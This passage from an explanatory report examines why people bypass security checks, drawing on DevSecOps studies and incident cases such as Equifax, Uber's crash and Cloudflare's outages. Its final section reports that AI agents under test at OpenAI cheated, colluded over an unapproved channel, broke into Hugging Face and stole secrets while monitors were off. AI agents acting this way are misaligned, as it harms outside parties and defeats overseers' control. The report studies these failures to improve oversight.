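Logs rarely show why someone bypassed a check, so researchers have also asked the people involved. Much of this research concerns DevSecOps. Software companies traditionally tested security late in development, often by hand. Many teams now merge changes into a shared copy of the program every day, and some release each change automatically once it passes the required tests. DevSecOps adds security tests to this automated sequence, called a *pipeline*.

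### One code change and four checks

Suppose a programmer at an online shop adds gift cards. The new code uses an outside library to draw barcodes and accidentally contains the password for the shop's payment service.

When the programmer uploads the change to the team's code store, a *secret scanner* searches it for passwords and keys. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studies a US software company whose scanner blocks uploads that contain them. The programmer can then delete the password, or bypass the scanner by adding a special phrase to the message that accompanies the change. Blocking the password at upload saves work, because once it is in the code store, everyone with access can read it and the team has to replace it.

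Next, a static analyser scans the code. It might flag that the gift-card form passes customers' text straight to the database, which would let an attacker run commands on the database. A *dependency scanner* then checks the barcode library against lists of known security holes. Finally, the change reaches a *release gate*, where a person or a program determines whether it goes live. The team can set each check to block the change or only warn about it, and there is usually a way to skip the check.

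| Check | If set to block | If set to warn | How people can skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner | Refuses the upload | Accepts the upload and alerts the programmer | Add a bypass phrase to the change |
| Static analyser | Stops the build when it finds a serious fault | Lists the fault beside the code | Suppress the warning or exclude the folder |
| Dependency scanner | Stops the build when a library has a known hole | Opens a task to update the library | Add the library to a list of accepted risks |
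| Release gate | Holds the release until someone approves it | Notifies the approver but releases anyway | Use a fast lane for urgent fixes |

If the team sets all four checks to warn, the password, the database fault and an unsafe library can all reach customers, even though every check worked.

People who skip security checks give three main reasons: the tool is slow or inaccurate, nobody is responsible for fixing what it finds, or the release date takes priority. Only the first is strictly a usability problem. Even a fast, accurate scanner would achieve little if nobody fixed what it found or if a manager refused to delay the release.

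### Tools that are slow or wrong

*Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies published between 2011 and June 2020 and sorted the obstacles into 21 groups. Problems with tools came up most often. Static analysers produce many false positives, and teams that release frequently have little time to examine them. Some scans are too slow to run on every small change. Tools that test a running program need someone to build, install and configure the program first. Some organisations were reluctant to adopt DevSecOps because they thought thorough security testing was incompatible with fast release.

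There is less evidence for these obstacles than a reader might expect from the number of studies. Three studies report complaints about static analysers' false positives, and one reports complaints about their slow scans. Rajapakse and colleagues cite the same interview study for seven of the 21 groups, so several of the obstacles may reflect the views of the same few developers.

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. The researchers asked whether the developers had ever deliberately avoided an analyser, watched most of them use one, and invited them to design a better one. All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile, but one said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." Nineteen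 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, and 15 that the tools didn't fit into their work, while 14 complained about the output, including false positives.

These counts show what annoyed people, which isn't necessarily what made them stop. Ten of the 20 also made positive comments about how easy the results were to understand. Some thought that false positives would be less of a burden if the tool presented its warnings better. If they were right, a team could make an analyser more tolerable without making it more accurate.

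*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviews 89 papers and finds that false positives are the most common complaint. More than two thirds of the papers mention them, nearly twice as many as mention poor output, the next most common. These figures measure how often researchers write about a problem, since a paper counts once whether it reports the complaint of one developer or of a hundred. The review also describes a pattern that fits the drift theory, in which a team sets up an analyser, finds that it needs continual attention, and gradually uses it less until it no longer serves its purpose.

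### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Security analysts receive alarms from systems that are already running. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

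The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to accept, so the figure doesn't mean that the detectors were wrong 99% of the time. For example, a tool may keep reporting an outdated version of Java that a company still needs. Other alarms are mistakes. One analyst had a customer, apparently a furniture seller, that set off an alarm every time it sold a "drop table", because that is also a command attackers use to delete data.

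This ambiguity may help explain a disagreement between studies. Alahmadi and colleagues note that the analysts interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count only the detector's mistakes will report far fewer false positives than those who count every alarm that needs no action. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts in the same line of work disagreed, so the findings depend partly on whom researchers ask.

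False alarms also affect whether a check is allowed to stop anything. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses that might disrupt business, because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. This supports the workaround theory, since people are taking away a check's power to block because it is inaccurate. But 14 of the 21 people interviewed worked at centres in Britain, and the researchers recruited participants through senior staff, so the sample may not be typical.

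### Why developers bypassed a secret scanner

Rahman and colleagues could compare developers' answers with the scanner's records. Between June 2019 and May 2020, the scanner raised about 142,000 warnings, and developers bypassed 51.4% of them. The researchers then sent a short survey to 451 developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous seven days, with a link to the relevant code. They received 113 replies.

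| What the developer said about the warning | Replies |
|---|---|
| It wasn't a real secret | 50 |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 16 |
| It was real, and we won't remove it | 16 |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 |
| The item was already in the code before my change | 7 |
| Another answer | 15 |

Rahman and colleagues report that developers classified half of the warnings as false positives, but that figure includes seven items that were already in the code. A password that was already in the code can still be real, so excluding those items gives a safer figure of 44%. At least 41 developers (36%) had knowingly bypassed a warning about a real secret, which a more accurate scanner would also have given them.

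The 16 who didn't plan to remove the secret mostly thought it didn't matter. They could choose several reasons, and eight said it wasn't used in a live product, while six said it protected nothing of much value. They may have underestimated the danger, because attackers can use access to an unimportant system to reach an important one. Company policy required teams to replace every exposed secret. From the answers of these 16 people, the researchers estimate that about 7% of all warnings, or roughly 10,000 a year, concern real secrets that developers let through and don't intend to remove.

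The nine who planned to postpone removing the secret gave 15 reasons. Four were that they didn't know what to use instead, three that fixing it immediately would endanger a deadline, and three that they had tried but found it too difficult in the time they had. Deadlines therefore look like a minor cause, but the researchers asked only those nine why they were delaying. Some of the 50 who called the warning false may also have been in a hurry and looked at it only briefly.

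Usability appears to have mattered even when the warning was right. In the logs, developers who removed a flagged item needed an average of 6.6 attempts to upload their work, compared with 2.6 for those who used the one-time bypass. Seven developers asked for a way to silence false alarms permanently, a feature the scanner already had.

### Findings that nobody owns

One developer in the studies that Rajapakse and colleagues reviewed said, "nobody wants to take responsibility for security because it adds nothing". Others resented losing control of their work and felt that security staff were judging it. Only nine of the 54 studies contributed to the "people" theme, which covers these problems. Rajapakse and colleagues consider such factors critical but less studied, so the low count isn't evidence that they are unimportant.

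Responsibility can be unclear even when everyone is willing to help. Two of the reasons for delay in Rahman's survey were that removing the secret would break other teams' services. In Alahmadi's interviews, an analyst described investigating a surge of unusual network traffic. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, didn't recognise it either. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling them, and a better detector would still have flagged the traffic.

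Centres that monitor other companies' networks often can't act on what they find. One analyst said his team could notify a customer but had no authority to shut anything down. Analysts in this position tend to report doubtful alarms, since missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. The customer then has to deal with the false alarms. Herley described the same incentive in people who write security rules.

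Wadhams (2024), in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, tried sending an analyser's findings to the issue tracker, where a team already keeps its tasks. This makes the findings easier to assign to somebody. Developers at the organisation that tested this said it made them more willing to use the analyser, but that doesn't show that they fixed more faults.

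### When the release date takes priority

Developers in Rajapakse's review described having to trade security against speed. This complaint is hard to separate from complaints about slow tools, because an hour-long scan hardly matters to a team that releases monthly but seriously obstructs one that releases ten times a day. A faster scan would help the second team, but not if it found a fault on launch day and the manager released anyway.

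Time pressure can also make a check useless even when it stays in place. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a catalogue of pipeline designs, warns that people under pressure to release may approve everything at a manual gate, making it redundant. The pipeline would still record an approval for every change. Faster approvals wouldn't solve this if the approver isn't free to refuse.

### How far to trust the answers

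Surveys and interviews are good evidence of people's motives and the pressure they feel, but much weaker evidence of how often they skip checks. Three quarters of the developers Rahman and colleagues contacted didn't reply, and those with the worst reasons for skipping checks may have been the least likely to respond. The researchers made the final survey anonymous because some developers in trial surveys had worried about being blamed. They didn't verify whether the warnings that developers called false really were.

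*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 156 software professionals who were well aware of DevSecOps, although few of their teams kept adapting their security tests to earlier results. It also describes an analysis of pipeline settings that found explicit security scanning in only a minority of projects. Logs can measure security practice directly. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years because earlier research had relied on asking people.

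People may not know their own reasons, either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their workplace and asked whether each one indicated a genuine problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. A developer who explains a week later why they bypassed a check may likewise give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

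Self-reports are least reliable on whether skipping a check did any harm, because developers may not realise that their code is insecure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would assess security, yet none produced a fully secure solution, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure.

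### How AI-written code has changed the load

Most of the adoption research predates coding agents, which can write whole changes faster than people can review them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers with varying levels of pre-AI experience, reports that they now think about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. This makes the review and the automatic checks that follow it more important.

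Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to analyse a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. Many writers said that the growing volume of code led reviewers to skim or approve without reading. Others found AI-written code harder to review because it looked polished, or because no human author could explain the intention behind it. One writer argued, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Another said that agents' code often contains real keys, which would give secret scanners more to catch.

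These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory to be tested. Their own count from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is more encouraging. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

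People began to check more as they gained experience, which is evidence against a simple version of the drift theory. But for 40.1% of agents' changes, only the developer who had asked for the work examined it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so a project can review a larger share of its changes while each review becomes shallower.

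### Teams that keep blocking gates

Some teams keep checks that can stop a release, often only where a mistake would be serious. Practitioners in Agarwal's sample recommend requiring a person's approval for changes to sensitive parts of a program, such as the code that handles sign-ins, and leaving routine changes to automatic tests. They expect this to cause less delay than holding up every change. The approach depends on sorting changes correctly, because a dangerous change that somebody labels routine won't need a person's approval.

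*Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* recommends that only authorised people be able to remove or bypass a gate, and that the pipeline record who admitted each change. It acknowledges that this conflicts with having a fast lane for urgent fixes, which may need a shorter review. Without a fast lane, a team might leave a known vulnerability unfixed while it waits for approval, but if the lane is easy to use, developers with ordinary deadlines will be tempted to call their changes urgent.

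Accuracy and having a say in the rules also matter. Several analysts in Alahmadi's study trusted alarms that combined evidence from multiple sources under rules their own team had written for the network. For software teams, the studies in Rajapakse's review suggest running scans in parallel, skipping code that will never go live, and appointing a "security champion" in each team.

The company that Rahman and colleagues studied let developers bypass its first check for secrets, but they couldn't dismiss the later checks in the same way. At least two more layers of scanning looked for secrets that had got past the first, and these could block a build or schedule a repair. Teams then had to replace an exposed secret by a date that security experts set. A developer could therefore keep working after a false alarm, but someone was still responsible for fixing a real secret. Nine of the 113 respondents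 volunteered that they appreciated the scanner, even though all of them had recently bypassed it. Rahman and colleagues didn't study the later scans, so they can't say how many real secrets those scans caught or how much work they delayed.

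## Incident reports: checks that were skipped and checks that stopped too much

A developer who bypasses a warning seldom learns whether it mattered. After a fatal accident or a worldwide outage, investigators or the company's engineers usually do find out, by reconstructing what each check did, sometimes minute by minute. In three of the cases below, a check had stopped working or somebody had muted it, which led to a data theft or deaths. In the other three, a check stopped far more than it should have.

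Incident reports show how a check came to be off or too strict, and who decided it. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people choose which cases to investigate by how they ended. For example, a train that ran with a broken warning system but didn't crash would rarely lead to a published inquiry.

### Equifax's inspection device

In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a US company that keeps credit records. They got in through a website where consumers dispute errors in those records. Equifax had put a device in front of the site to decrypt its traffic so that one tool could detect intrusions and another could block them. The device needed a current digital certificate, but its certificate had expired.

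By default, the device let traffic through even with an expired certificate, according to a House of Representatives report quoted in Stack Exchange's *Chain of causality in Equifax breach*. The traffic stayed encrypted, so the two tools behind the device kept running but couldn't read it. The default presumably exists because blocking the traffic would take a customer's website offline over a missed certificate renewal.

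The official accounts differ on how long the device let traffic pass uninspected. *Data Protection*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the expiry about ten months before the breach. The attackers then took data for about two and a half months, so by GAO's figures the traffic went uninspected for a little over a year. The House investigators dated the expiry to 31 January 2016 and counted nineteen months without inspection, although that date is just under eighteen months before Equifax discovered the attack on 29 July 2017.

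An administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate, which restarted inspection, and then noticed system commands that weren't part of normal operations. Equifax took the site offline the next day. By then the attackers had run about 9,000 database queries over 76 days. Inspection exposed the attack once it could read the traffic, which is unusually direct evidence that it could have caught the theft earlier.

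If the device had failed closed, the website would have stopped working when the certificate expired, and someone would probably have renewed it within days. But SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes the House committee as saying that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. If all those monitoring devices had failed closed, Equifax could have had repeated outages, and a manager might well have told engineers to change the setting back. A device that kept the site running but alerted a named person every day would have avoided both problems. Equifax disputed many of the committee's findings.

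The device was only one of several failures, which fits Rasmussen's account of layered defences. GAO reports that Equifax used an out-of-date list of administrators when it circulated the warning about the flaw that let the attackers in, and that a later scan missed the flaw. According to SDM, a security trade magazine, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Equifax's security team had ordered repairs within 48 hours but that the company never confirmed that anyone had made them. Unencrypted passwords then gave the attackers access to 48 more databases. The logs survived, and Equifax used them to work out what the attackers had taken, but logging had not prevented any of the theft.

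### Uber's delayed braking

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the full report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour.

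The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that both were deactivated while Uber's own system was driving. This was because the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

Uber had also limited its software's ability to brake in an emergency. In an early account quoted in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), the NTSB wrote that Uber didn't enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the operator to step in. IEEE Spectrum later described a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added because of false alarms.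 When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second and handed control to the operator. The two accounts differ on whether the system was designed to alert the operator.

As the car approached Herzberg, its software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier path, so it didn't predict a collision or slow the car. It detected the danger about a second before impact, and the suppression began. A car at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres in a second, and hard braking can cut its speed by roughly 15 miles per hour in that time. Braking might have made the impact less severe, even if it was too late to prevent it.

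Uber had reason to avoid needless braking, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is uncomfortable, and the driver behind may run into it. Streetsblog USA relays a report that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year, which would have made jerky braking harder to tolerate. But the delay applied only after the software had detected an emergency, when a second matters most, and it did not make the detector more accurate.

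With the automatic braking suppressed, the operator was the last check. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's division contributed. Companies put operators in such cars because the software makes mistakes, but an operator who has seen it drive well for hours has little reason to keep watching. Anthropic's paid testers were in a similar position after dozens of uneventful prompts.

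After the fatal crash, Uber dropped the one-second delay and changed its radar's frequency so that the Volvo's own braking could stay on. The conflict between the two systems therefore had a technical solution, but Uber did not look for it until after the crash.

### A train without its warning system

On 19 September 1997, a passenger train from Swansea to London ran past a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train. Seven people died. The train had an Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a bell in the cab when the signal ahead is clear and a horn when it isn't. AWS is a soft stop because the driver can dismiss the warning, but it applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn. The AWS in the leading cab had developed a fault, and staff had "isolated" it, or switched it off.

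The train's log book recorded that AWS was isolated when the driver took over at Cardiff, according to people quoted by The Independent. Normal procedure was to carry on to the destination and take the train out of service there. British Railways had ruled in 1978 that, with one exception, trains fitted with AWS must not enter service with it isolated. The industry had therefore long recognised the danger, but it was more willing to let a train finish its journey without AWS than to let one start.

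There are good reasons to let a train without working AWS keep running, because a train that stops where it breaks down strands its passengers and blocks the line behind it. But the operating company, Great Western Trains, could have turned the train round at Swansea so that the cab with working AWS was in front. The BBC reported that the company's lawyer accepted it was at fault for not doing this, and for not assessing the risk of letting trains run without AWS. He added that the whole industry had failed to appreciate how important the system was.

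This changes the earlier calculation of when to fail closed, in which C was the loss from stopping the action. If there is a less disruptive safe alternative, the expected harm should be compared with the loss from that alternative. For example, turning a train round causes a delay, which is less disruptive than cancelling hundreds of people's journeys. A railway that considers only cancelling the train or carrying on will carry on too often.

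The train also had a stronger check, Automatic Train Protection (ATP), in which a computer slows the train at yellow signals and stops it at red ones. The Independent reported that drivers couldn't override ATP and that it would have prevented the crash, but it wasn't in operation. Early reports said it was still on trial and had allegedly proved unreliable when fitted to existing trains. With both systems off, safety depended on the driver's attention, which the systems were meant to back up.

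The official report named the driver's "unexplained inattention" as the primary cause but ranked failures by the operating company and Railtrack, which ran the track, as equally important (The Irish Times, *Rail system and driver both blamed*). Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges, Great Western Trains pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and the inquiry made 93 recommendations, according to The National Archives. Britain later fitted its main lines with a simpler system that, at many signals, automatically brakes a train that passes a red light.

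### Google's request checker

Before a Google Cloud service answers a request from a customer's program, a component called Service Control checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control began crashing worldwide, and Google rejected requests that it should have accepted. Google (2025) said the outage lasted three hours and listed dozens of affected products, including Gmail. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI and Shopify among the other companies affected.

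*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on Ventrata's status page, reproduces Google's full report on the outage, which also disrupted Ventrata's checkout. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. On 12 June an automatic update introduced a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed whenever it read the blank fields.

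Service Control crashed because its programmers hadn't written code to handle such an error. The crash blocked requests that needed its approval, though nobody at Google seems to have decided that this check should fail closed. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and restored service by bypassing the quota check. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, which delayed recovery there.

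The outage also took down other checks. Google's status service stopped working, so the company's first public notice came about an hour late. According to Ventrata's copy of the report, customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud had no signal that something was wrong.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed. This is an easy decision for quotas, because if the quota check is down for three hours, some customers will use more than their share, which usually does little harm. Authorisation is different, because letting unauthorised requests through could expose customers' data. Google's published promise doesn't distinguish between the two. Google presumably didn't intend it to cover authorisation, but a company that has just apologised for an outage has more reason to promise availability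 than to list exceptions.

### Cloudflare's bot detector and firewall

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), traces the first of two outages to the component that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Customers can use the score to block bots. The scoring model reads a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to keep up with attackers. A change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicate entries, taking it past a limit of 200 features, when Cloudflare normally used about 60.

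Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling software crashed on the oversized file, and visitors saw error pages. The timeline shows about three hours of disruption to most core traffic, although Cloudflare later put it at two hours and ten minutes. The older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. This did not harm customers who ignored the scores, but customers who used them to block likely bots would have turned away many human visitors. So a check can fail open in one component and still cause blocking in the next, if that component treats a missing score as a bad one.

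Security checks also slowed the recovery. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, stopped working during the outage, so many customers couldn't log in to their control panels to change their settings. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan, acknowledges that the company's own staff also had trouble reaching the tools they needed.

Some customers may have responded by avoiding Cloudflare altogether. Krebs on Security (2025) printed a list of questions for companies to ask themselves afterwards, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices and whether anyone had set up new services "just for now" that had become permanent. The questions don't show how many companies did this, but they match the workaround theory's prediction that temporary detours set up after a hard stop stay in use once the check is working again.

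The second outage began on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Its firewall needed to examine more of each request, and an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers didn't need the tool that day, so they switched it off. According to Cloudflare (2025), switching it off triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic lost service for about 25 minutes. TechInformed lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai among the sites that went down.

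The error affected only customers on the older software who had also switched on Cloudflare's ready-made firewall rules. For 25 minutes, these customers were worse off than those who had chosen less protection, even though the rules themselves were not faulty.

The same day, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical traffic systems. If a settings file was corrupt, those systems would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare also planned automatic measures to keep engineers from accidentally making the checks strict again. In most of the cases discussed so far, by contrast, a binding check becomes less strict because nobody defends it.

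By May 2026 the policy had become more selective. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update, published after the work, describes systems that first use the last settings known to work, which it calls "fail stale". If those aren't available, they fail open or closed, depending on which is better for that product. The bot detector would use its old file and let traffic through only if it had no old file.

Failing stale often gets most of the benefit of both alternatives, because yesterday's bot file will still catch most of the bots that were active then. It is less suitable for a list of who may enter a system, because an employee dismissed this morning would still be on yesterday's list.

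### The seat-belt interlock

Google and Cloudflare stopped more than they meant to, whereas the US government stopped cars from starting on purpose. By the early 1970s new cars had seat belts, but most people didn't wear them, so the federal safety regulator required an interlock in most cars of the 1974 model year. The engine wouldn't start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts, and sensors were meant to detect drivers who left the belt permanently buckled behind them.

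The seat-belt interlock failed closed, so a faulty sensor could keep the car from starting. So could a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat. Carmakers fitted an emergency button under the hood, but many owners disconnected the system or paid a mechanic to do it. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first interlock cars went on sale, Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Anger at the interlock therefore also weakened the buzzer, which only warned drivers.

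Even a reliable interlock would have produced many complaints. Suppose it wrongly refuses one start in 1,000 and each car starts four times a day. A typical owner then gets stuck only about once every eight months, but among a million cars, 4,000 people a day can't start theirs, and some of them will be late for work or alone in a dark car park. Everyone who dislikes seat belts also has to deal with the interlock on every trip, even when it works perfectly.

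The interlock got more people to wear belts while it lasted, so it probably saved lives. As in the hospital trial of the warfarin alert, the people it inconvenienced knew who they were, but most of the people it saved didn't. Its designers had planned for breakdowns by including an emergency button, but the interlock still didn't last. This supports the workaround theory's claim that, for a hard stop to survive, it must be technically reliable and people must also accept what it demands of them when it works.

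### How the failures came to light

The cases differ most in how soon somebody noticed the failure and in whether anybody had chosen what the check would do.

| Case | What happened without a working check | Had somebody chosen this? | When the people responsible knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Traffic passed uninspected | It was the device's default setting | After a year or more |
| Uber | The car delayed emergency braking | Yes, because of false alarms | From the start |
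| Southall | The train ran without warnings | Yes, carrying on was normal procedure | Before the crash |
| Google | Requests failed | Apparently not; the code didn't handle the error | Within two minutes |
| Cloudflare, November | Websites showed errors | Apparently not; the code didn't handle the error | Within about three minutes |
| Cloudflare, December | Websites showed errors | Apparently not; the code didn't handle the error | Within about three minutes |
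| Seat-belt interlock | The car didn't start | Yes, the regulator required the interlock | At the next attempt to start |

Equifax is the only case in which a check failed open without anyone knowing. At Uber and Great Western Trains, the problem was visible, but those responsible treated the remaining human check as good enough. An alert that AWS was off would have changed little at Southall, because the log book already recorded it and no rule made anyone act on the entry.

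Google's and Cloudflare's outages show how a single visible failure can make a check optional. Thousands of customers notice an outage within minutes, journalists report it, and the company has to promise that it won't happen again. The simplest promise is that the check will no longer be able to stop anything. The engineers who make that change may be right, but if some bots later get through, few customers will trace the harm to it. The drift theory predicts this difference in how visible the two kinds of failure are.

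Letting requests through when a bad settings file breaks the check may be right, because the failure affects everybody at once and most of the requests it would stop are harmless. A bot benefits only if it happens to arrive during the failure, unlike an attacker who blocks a browser's certificate query. A few hours of extra bots also usually do much less damage than a few hours without a website. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity blog, 2025) points out that engineers are always trading such risks against each other, even when they don't realise it.

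Whether the firewall should fail open, letting requests through unchecked, depends on the customer. Suppose an online shop gets 10,000 requests a minute and earns one cent from each. A 25-minute outage costs it $2,500. If one request in 100,000 tries to exploit a newly published flaw, two or three attempts will arrive in those 25 minutes. A shop that has already fixed the flaw should want the firewall to fail open, but one that hasn't, and would lose $1 million in a break-in, should prefer the outage. On 5 December, days after the React flaw became public, Cloudflare probably had many customers of both kinds. It said some services would likely let customers choose.

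After the outages, Cloudflare also made the checks on its own engineers' changes stricter. It now releases most settings changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors increase. It has written its engineering standards into a mandatory rulebook, and an AI system reviews code against it. Code that may break a rule needs an additional review by a person. Cloudflare could be stricter with its engineers while letting more of its customers' traffic through because a mistaken objection during review delays one engineer's change, whereas a mistaken block in live traffic can take thousands of websites offline.

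## What AI laboratories report about their own monitoring

AI laboratories attach safety checks to their own models during training and testing, before any customer uses them. The most detailed public account of how such checks performed is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. It covers an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

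The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw in a program and write an attack that uses it. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat instead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over an unapproved channel and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

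### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and tools picked up signs of trouble for more than seven weeks before the company began shutting the evaluation down.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message channel like the later one, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the channel |
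| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal software service, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
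| 11 to 13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and connected them to the attack the next day |

The people who received the alert on 27 June linked the scanning to the evaluation and to the unapproved messages, but the run continued for another week. The company took the service offline only after it had stopped working. That fits the drift theory's claim that people respond sooner to a failure that interrupts them than to one that doesn't. But the responders on 5 July also had stronger evidence, because they found an unauthorised administrator account.

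Even on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the security tool raised the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took control of more internal machines.

### Three reasons the checks did not bind

OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for ExploitGym. Its products use classifiers to stop models from helping with dangerous cyberattacks, but OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do without them. With the classifiers on, ExploitGym would have measured how often they intervened. This is a good reason to remove a check that blocks the model, but not a monitor that only reads what agents do and alerts someone, because reading doesn't change the score.

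OpenAI had monitors of that kind, which read a model's chain of thought. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that before the incident they covered many of the company's training runs for advanced models and most of its internal coding agents, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

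The only more specific explanation comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Neither he nor OpenAI, in its reports, says that the company left the monitors off to save computing power or to avoid slowing researchers down, so the gap can't be counted as a case of usability pressure. It also isn't drift in the simple sense, because nobody had weakened a monitor that once covered these runs.

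OpenAI says the controls isolating its test environments balanced security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. The rules were stricter for some tasks than others because some required an agent to install software or browse the web.

The alert of 27 June involved a different problem. The check was running and detected real misbehaviour, but people who saw the alert let the work go on, so a more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped. OpenAI doesn't say why they thought this was acceptable. It has since promised clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

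### Whether the missing checks would have worked

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an outside commentary, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents.

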